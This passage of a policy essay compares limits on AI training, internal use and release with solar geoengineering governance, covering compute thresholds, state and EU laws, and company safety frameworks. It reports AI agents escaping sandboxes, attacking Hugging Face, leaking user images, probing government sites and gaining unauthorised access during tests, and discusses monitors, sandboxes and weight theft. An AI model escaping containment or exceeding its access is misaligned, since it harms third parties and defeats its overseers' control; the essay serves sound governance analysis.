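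He also warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ can miss capable models. He said an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, went unregulated for that reason. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish thinks the lower figure might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. This possible disadvantage makes its recommendation more credible than most corporate advice on regulation, although a company of Anthropic's size can afford the paperwork more easily than a newcomer.

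The treaty proposals are more exposed to better algorithms than the laws are. A ban that starts at 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026 even if they had used ten times as much compute. A ban at 10²⁴ would have stopped any that used even 2 × 10²⁴, but inspectors would have to find much smaller groups of chips. Some plans for slowing AI would let developers publish better algorithms, on the assumption that governments will be monitoring every group of chips large enough to exploit them. backslashN raises the concern that unmonitored chips may soon be enough, or already are.

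Governments can adjust their thresholds. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act of Parliament, and can impose the extra duties on a capable model that falls below it. California's technology department must recommend updates every year from 2027, though the legislature would have to adopt them.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computation that goes into making AI more capable, rather than setting a threshold for individual training runs. In their illustration, this share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, while serving customers takes 51 per cent. Companies would log every job for auditors, and Dean and Larsen estimate that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. But somebody would have to decide which jobs count as capabilities research. Governments would likewise have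 to decide what counts as "development" of solar geoengineering if they stopped funding it, as Biermann and colleagues asked.

### The limits that OpenAI proposed

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they still think building smarter AI is imperative. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before exceeding each limit.

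Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss, which is about 2.1 in this example. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on progress would set a minimum perplexity.

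Whether the limit would apply to training or release depends largely on what it measures. Kaplan explains that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. Developers can track this loss during pretraining. A company without adequate safeguards would have to stop the run when the model reached the limit, or plan a smaller run from the start. Continuing past that point would break the limit even if nobody ever used the model. This is a limit on training, although Altman and Brockman present it as a limit on superintelligence.

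They tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. Developers would have to judge that before the new model existed, mostly from earlier models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed the idea a week earlier, allowed for measurements other than loss. If one of these required testing the finished model, that part of the limit could apply only after training.

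A perplexity limit would weaken less than a computation threshold as pretraining algorithms improve, because perplexity reflects those improvements. A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers it to a computation threshold for this reason. But Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

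Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of the gap. Among models with published weights, scores on a general index of ability rose 52 per cent as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did at the frontier overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a cap gave companies a stronger reason to improve their models in other ways.

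Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal has no starting value, inspector or penalty. It does not restrict anyone until developers agree on these.

### What the EU leaves alone

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model or system on the market or into service. It also exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. The Act therefore would not stop a company from training a dangerous model in a European laboratory.

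The exemption for testing does not cover temporary trials in real-world conditions, outside a laboratory or simulation. To run such a trial of a system that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, the developer needs an approved plan and usually the participants' informed consent. The trial can last six months, with one extension of up to six more, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

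The EU's scientific advisers recommend a similar division for solar geoengineering, allowing indoor research and requiring a permit for small outdoor tests. The AI rule also has a close equivalent to ARIA's requirement that effects be short-lived or reversible. Because the AI rule depends on where a trial takes place, regulators do not need a size limit like those proposed for sulphur releases, but the rule assumes that a laboratory test stays in the laboratory.

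The Act partly covers training. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10²⁵ operations, which can be before training ends. It must then assess and reduce serious risks and protect the weights from theft. These duties apply to companies that put models on the European market. An explanatory passage in the Act indicates that they do not cover a model the developer uses only for internal processes, unless the model is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights.

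### Internal use in California and New York

A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to have a safety plan and a means of shutting a model down before they began training it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure.

SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to somebody else, which excludes internal use, but the law has separate rules for internal use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they review risks before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. These companies send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months or on another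 reasonable schedule.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It counted a developer's own use as deployment, so the prohibition would have been an enforceable limit on internal use. Lawmakers dropped the prohibition when they rewrote the act in 2026 to follow California's SB 53. The current act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, treats internal use in much the same way as SB 53.

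Neither law would stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally if the company published its framework, followed it and reported honestly. The laws are more like the public register that Parson and Keith proposed for small experiments than like a moratorium.

OpenAI supports both laws. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the company's June blueprint would write them and similar state laws into federal law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. He also describes a stricter rule the company set for itself, under which it had to evaluate whether its Astra model behaved as intended before more staff could use it.

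### One model under two access rules

Anthropic's strongest public models are an example of a limit on release. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

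The arrangement began in June with version 5. When somebody asked Fable 5 about certain subjects, a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

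A regulator could copy this arrangement, which lets a hospital laboratory use abilities that Anthropic withholds from the public. No government could do the same with solar geoengineering, because the particles would affect everyone. But the AI arrangement depends on the safeguards working, careful vetting, and nobody stealing the weights. Anthropic suspects that no model can yet be made perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around the safeguards.

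The US government acted on that weakness three days after the June launch by ordering Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch the models off for every customer to be sure of complying. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, but the examples it had seen revealed only minor, already known software flaws. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after the Commerce Department reviewed the security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

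The episode shows that a government can withdraw a model within hours if the weights are still on the developer's computers. It also shows that a limit on access can cover internal use, although this one applied by nationality. The order did not require Anthropic to delete the model, and American employees could presumably continue working with it.

Access rules for released models also don't cover stronger models that a company keeps to itself. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2 on overall ability, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out.

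The table places each measure at the earliest step where it would restrict a developer.

| Measure | Earliest step | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Training | Developing superintelligence until both conditions are met |
| Draft treaty | Research before planning | Restricted algorithm research, and training above 10²⁴ operations |
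| Dean and Larsen's limit | Research before planning | Capabilities research above an agreed share of computation |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Training | Pretraining past an agreed perplexity without adequate safeguards |
| EU AI Act | Training, for notification only | Real-world trials and market release that break its rules |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Internal use | No model outright; they penalise failures to publish, report or follow a framework |
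| OpenAI's rule for Astra | Internal use | Wider use by staff before an evaluation |
| US directive of June 2026 | Internal use | All access by foreign nationals |
| Fable and Mythos access rules | Release to selected users | Public access to some cybersecurity and biology abilities |

None of these measures specifically bans publishing a model's weights, the one step nobody can undo. The draft treaty would prevent the publication of weights for new models above its limit, because training those models would be illegal. Lehane argues that safety rules for the most capable models should not become a policy against open weights.

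### Why a ban on public funding would do little

If applied to AI, the non-use agreement's commitment on public funding would barely affect the most advanced systems. Solar geoengineering research depends partly on government grants, but the leading AI companies pay for training from sales and private investment. Some state investment funds own shares in these companies, but other investors could probably replace that money.

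A funding ban would mainly hurt universities, which train much smaller models than AI companies do and carry out some of the independent research on safety. Regulators would then depend even more on what the companies told them. Refusing patents would also achieve little, since a company can protect a model by keeping its weights secret.

Governments have more influence over the chips used to train AI, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones and large training runs need thousands of them. Governments could use that influence to limit training regardless of who funded it, but a fixed limit on computing power would become less effective each year as better algorithms allowed developers to train equally capable models with less computing.

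## What can happen before an AI model is released

A limit on release protects people only from dangers that begin at release. The dangers of solar geoengineering do so almost entirely, because sulphur dioxide does not affect the climate until it is released. But an AI model can have serious effects before release. Its developer can use it to build the next model, a thief can copy it, and it can break into other people's computers during a test.

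### Research done by unreleased models

As soon as a model works, its developer can use it for research tasks such as writing code, running experiments or monitoring training runs. The developer can then use the results to build the next model. A limit on release does not affect this work, because it does not require customers.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts finished tasks instead. Of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent without help in October, double the share in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports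 that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex tasks that involved writing code to run models. OpenAI says people are still central to the work.

These percentages don't measure speed. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude led took no time, and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, Anthropic's research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the speed this way, Claude would have to lead half the work. The estimate is consistent with Anthropic's view in August, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The calculation ignores the time people spend checking the agents' work, but also the extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have run.

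At that rate, a company that kept a model unreleased for a year would do about 16 months' research in that year. The next model would arrive sooner and presumably be a better researcher. A moratorium that covered only release would allow this to continue.

In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, so the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. But it made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

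By November METR was less comfortable. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic has described a scenario in which AI improves itself at a pace limited only by the supply of computing power. It fears that rare faults could then grow "more frequent but less understood until we lose control", as quoted by The Decoder.

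Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also treats internal use as a more likely source of catastrophic harm than customer use for some forms of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). This is plausible because a model used internally may write the code that trains and monitors its successor, whereas customers usually use models for their own affairs.

A release limit could also cover internal use, as some company rules partly do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to internal use only if a model might get around human oversight. Under a stricter rule, it would be hard to separate testing from use, just as it is hard to separate experiments from deployment under a moratorium on deploying solar geoengineering. A researcher who asks a model to improve some training code, to see whether it can, has tested the model, but if the researcher keeps the improved code,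 the company has also used the model.

### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can ignore any limit on its release. A model with 200 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

The thief would need chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it. Producing one token takes about two operations for each weight. If training took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, as in the earlier example, the thief could produce about 60 trillion tokens before using as much computation as the training did. A stolen aircraft design would be much less useful to a country that wanted to start injecting sulphur dioxide, because the country would still have to build the fleet.

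Someone who stole a model could also get around limits on who may use it. In June, some of Fable's safeguards passed requests to a weaker model, and a thief could run the stolen weights without that step.

Most public information about how well companies protect their weights comes from the companies themselves. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists the measures in OpenAI's framework, which include encrypting unreleased weights, requiring several people to approve sensitive actions, and restricting outgoing connections from the isolated environments in which models run. These precautions are sensible, but a list of them is no evidence that they would stop a determined government. Anthropic's risk report discusses weight security as one way to block harmful actions by the company's own models, so the defences have to work against the models themselves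 as well as outside thieves.

Limiting the rate of outgoing data is especially useful for protecting model weights because the files are large. At one megabyte a second, copying 400 gigabytes would take more than four and a half days, which gives security staff time to notice. Smaller secrets are harder to protect this way. A description of a better training algorithm might fit in an email, and a company that stole it could train an equivalent model.

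Indirect evidence about the defences against theft is discouraging. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July 2026 thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment, known as a sandbox, and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face. In some incidents that OpenAI disclosed afterwards, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images onto the internet. Containing a model is a different problem from preventing its theft, but both depend on controlling what crosses the company's network.

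A limit on training protects against theft more thoroughly than a limit on release, because nobody can steal a model that was never trained, though earlier models would still need protection. A limit on release helps a little, because a company that serves millions of customers needs copies of the weights on many more machines than one whose model is used only by its staff.

### Accidents during training and testing

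The July attack happened while OpenAI was testing models, so a rule about release would not have prevented it. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal use and the most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models above a certain level of ability. It estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computation being monitored.

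Under the August rules, staff were supposed to receive an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system finding something worrying. They had to pause the work unless they could confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring relied partly on the model's written reasoning, which does not always accurately describe what the model is trying to do (Fortune, 2026).

Despite these improvements, a research model exploited a configuration error on 20 September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk*. Kahn reported that, before resuming, OpenAI planned to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test its defences with more simulated attacks.

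Several rules followed:

- OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, a change that Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported in October.
- Teams of OpenAI's own models keep trying to escape from the sandboxes, to find weaknesses first. If a research model does reach the internet, the system automatically pauses the work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).
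- A central system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt a job. It also stops all output if the system itself fails.
- A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it cannot yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as the ones in those industries.

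OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches a "Critical" level of ability, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. These rules resemble the permits that the EU's scientific advisers want for outdoor experiments on solar geoengineering, except that OpenAI grants its own approval.

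OpenAI has sometimes decided against its immediate commercial interest. On 28 September it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", said Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. A release limit can work well in such a case, but the developers had to train Astra before they could discover the problem.

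Anthropic, like OpenAI, has had accidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected Claude to the real internet. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds for release, which is normal in such tests because evaluators want to see what a model can do.

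A model is easiest to assess with its safeguards off, but an accident during such a test is more likely to do harm. A release limit that required more testing could therefore cause more accidents unless it also set rules for the tests. A training limit would prevent only accidents involving models above its threshold, so a developer could still connect an older model to the wrong network.

### What only a trained model can reveal

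The case for allowing training is that developers can measure many of a model's abilities and faults only after training it. Before then, they know how much computation they will use and can predict some test scores, but they cannot predict how the model will behave when it works alone for days.

In July, OpenAI found new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its tests before deployment had missed these failures. The company paused access and used the failures to design new tests. A limit on training would have prevented both the failures and what OpenAI learned from them, as would a limit on release that banned all internal use.

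Developers can learn something from smaller models first. In August OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. This is like starting with a ten-tonne release of sulphur dioxide before considering 25,000 tonnes, and similarly, a small model may not show the faults of a large one. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

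However, a training limit would still let researchers study every model below it, and those models are poorly understood. The limit would stop research on stronger models, but nobody needs to know how to control those unless somebody is going to build them. As with solar geoengineering, the value of the lost knowledge depends on whether the ban would hold. If a rival trained a stronger model anyway, governments would face it without earlier tests to draw on. If every developer obeyed, the lost knowledge would matter much less, though society would also forgo whatever good the stronger models might have done.

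In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the company's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

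The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. METR had much better access for its November review of automated research, which also found that the risk from the July models was low.

If the risk is low because models have limited capabilities, a training limit preserves that protection. A release limit doesn't, because the next model becomes more capable during training and can start work inside the company immediately. The company then has to rely more on its safeguards and alignment training, in which METR had less confidence. Anthropic has since trained stronger models, including the unreleased one from November in Kaplan's charts, so a judgement about July may already be too optimistic.

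METR thought the risk was low in July, so the review does not show that governments should have stopped training then. It fits better with a limit somewhat above current abilities, which developers could exceed only with stronger evidence of safety. Somebody would still have to decide what evidence was good enough, and METR could not find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities even with access to the finished model.

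### Solar geoengineering and AI on four points

The comparison in this table is an inference from the evidence on each technology, not a published finding.

| Point | Solar geoengineering | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can a test be kept small? | Yes, the amount released limits the effect | Only while the sandbox holds |
| Time from finished research to use | Years, mostly to build aircraft and bases | None for internal use; possibly a day for release |
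| Is a breach visible? | A large programme is, but a small test may not be | A public release is; a large training run can be if governments monitor chips; internal use is not |
| Who pays? | Philanthropists, governments and investors | Mostly companies, from sales and private investment |

The strongest argument for small outdoor experiments is that ten tonnes of sulphur dioxide cannot cool the planet by a whole degree, whatever mistakes the scientists make. This argument does not apply to AI, because a model that gets onto the internet during a small test can do as much damage as its abilities and the defences of other computers allow. Only the sandbox keeps the test small, and OpenAI paused training twice in less than three months because of escapes.

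One argument against solar geoengineering research is weaker for AI. Robock and his colleagues objected that nobody could test stratospheric aerosol injection without using it on a large scale. An AI developer can test a finished model on the kinds of task customers would give it, and learn a great deal before release. But the developer cannot reproduce everything that millions of users will try, or the effects on society when they all have access at once.

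The difference in timing matters most for a moratorium on deployment. Governments can leave much solar geoengineering research alone because using the technology would still require years of construction. OpenAI decided on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity abilities. By 1 September, less than four weeks later, it had concluded that the model did have them and was describing the safeguards for release in *Path to Astra*. Internal use could begin even sooner.

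The momentum argument is therefore stronger for AI. McKinnon's account of how solar geoengineering research leads to deployment holds only if scientists insist on a full-scale test. An AI company's own researchers are among the first users of each new model. The company benefits at once, and using the model makes the next one easier to build. Safety researchers use the models too, so some of the momentum could lead to better safeguards.

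The public would soon notice a released AI model, just as observers would notice a fleet of injection aircraft. Before deployment, different steps could go unnoticed. In solar geoengineering, a government might miss a small experiment near the beginning. In AI, it could detect a large training run if it monitored the chips, but might then not know what the company did with the finished model.

Even the company may not know that an incident has happened. Anthropic did not find its fourth incident until August, about seven months after it happened, because an earlier search had missed some records. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other cases as serious. Outsiders sometimes notice incidents that a developer has not confirmed. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*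 (Condon, 2026) reports that the evaluation firm Transluce found agents, apparently OpenAI's, trying unsuccessfully to hack into a Department of Education website.

Inspectors inside the companies could make internal use easier to check. OpenAI announced in November that it would host assessors from METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on secure access, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The arrangement is a pilot by one company, so it could not yet be used to verify a moratorium. Anthropic has said that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing advanced AI, and wants such a pause to be verifiable.

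A moratorium on deployment would also affect funding differently in the two fields. A company developing solar geoengineering has few sales before deployment, so a moratorium would mainly disappoint its investors. AI companies use sales to help pay for training, so a limit on release could slow their research. In the short run, it could instead speed up research, because companies could move chips from serving customers to research. Which effect is larger would depend on how long investors were willing to fund models the companies couldn't sell.

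A research funder can also impose conditions, as ARIA does when it requires an independent review before an outdoor experiment. No public funder has comparable power over the leading AI companies, which lose money by waiting and still decide for themselves when most of their internal tests are safe enough to start. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped from test environments. The state is seeking a court order that would require safeguards rather than leave them to the company's discretion.
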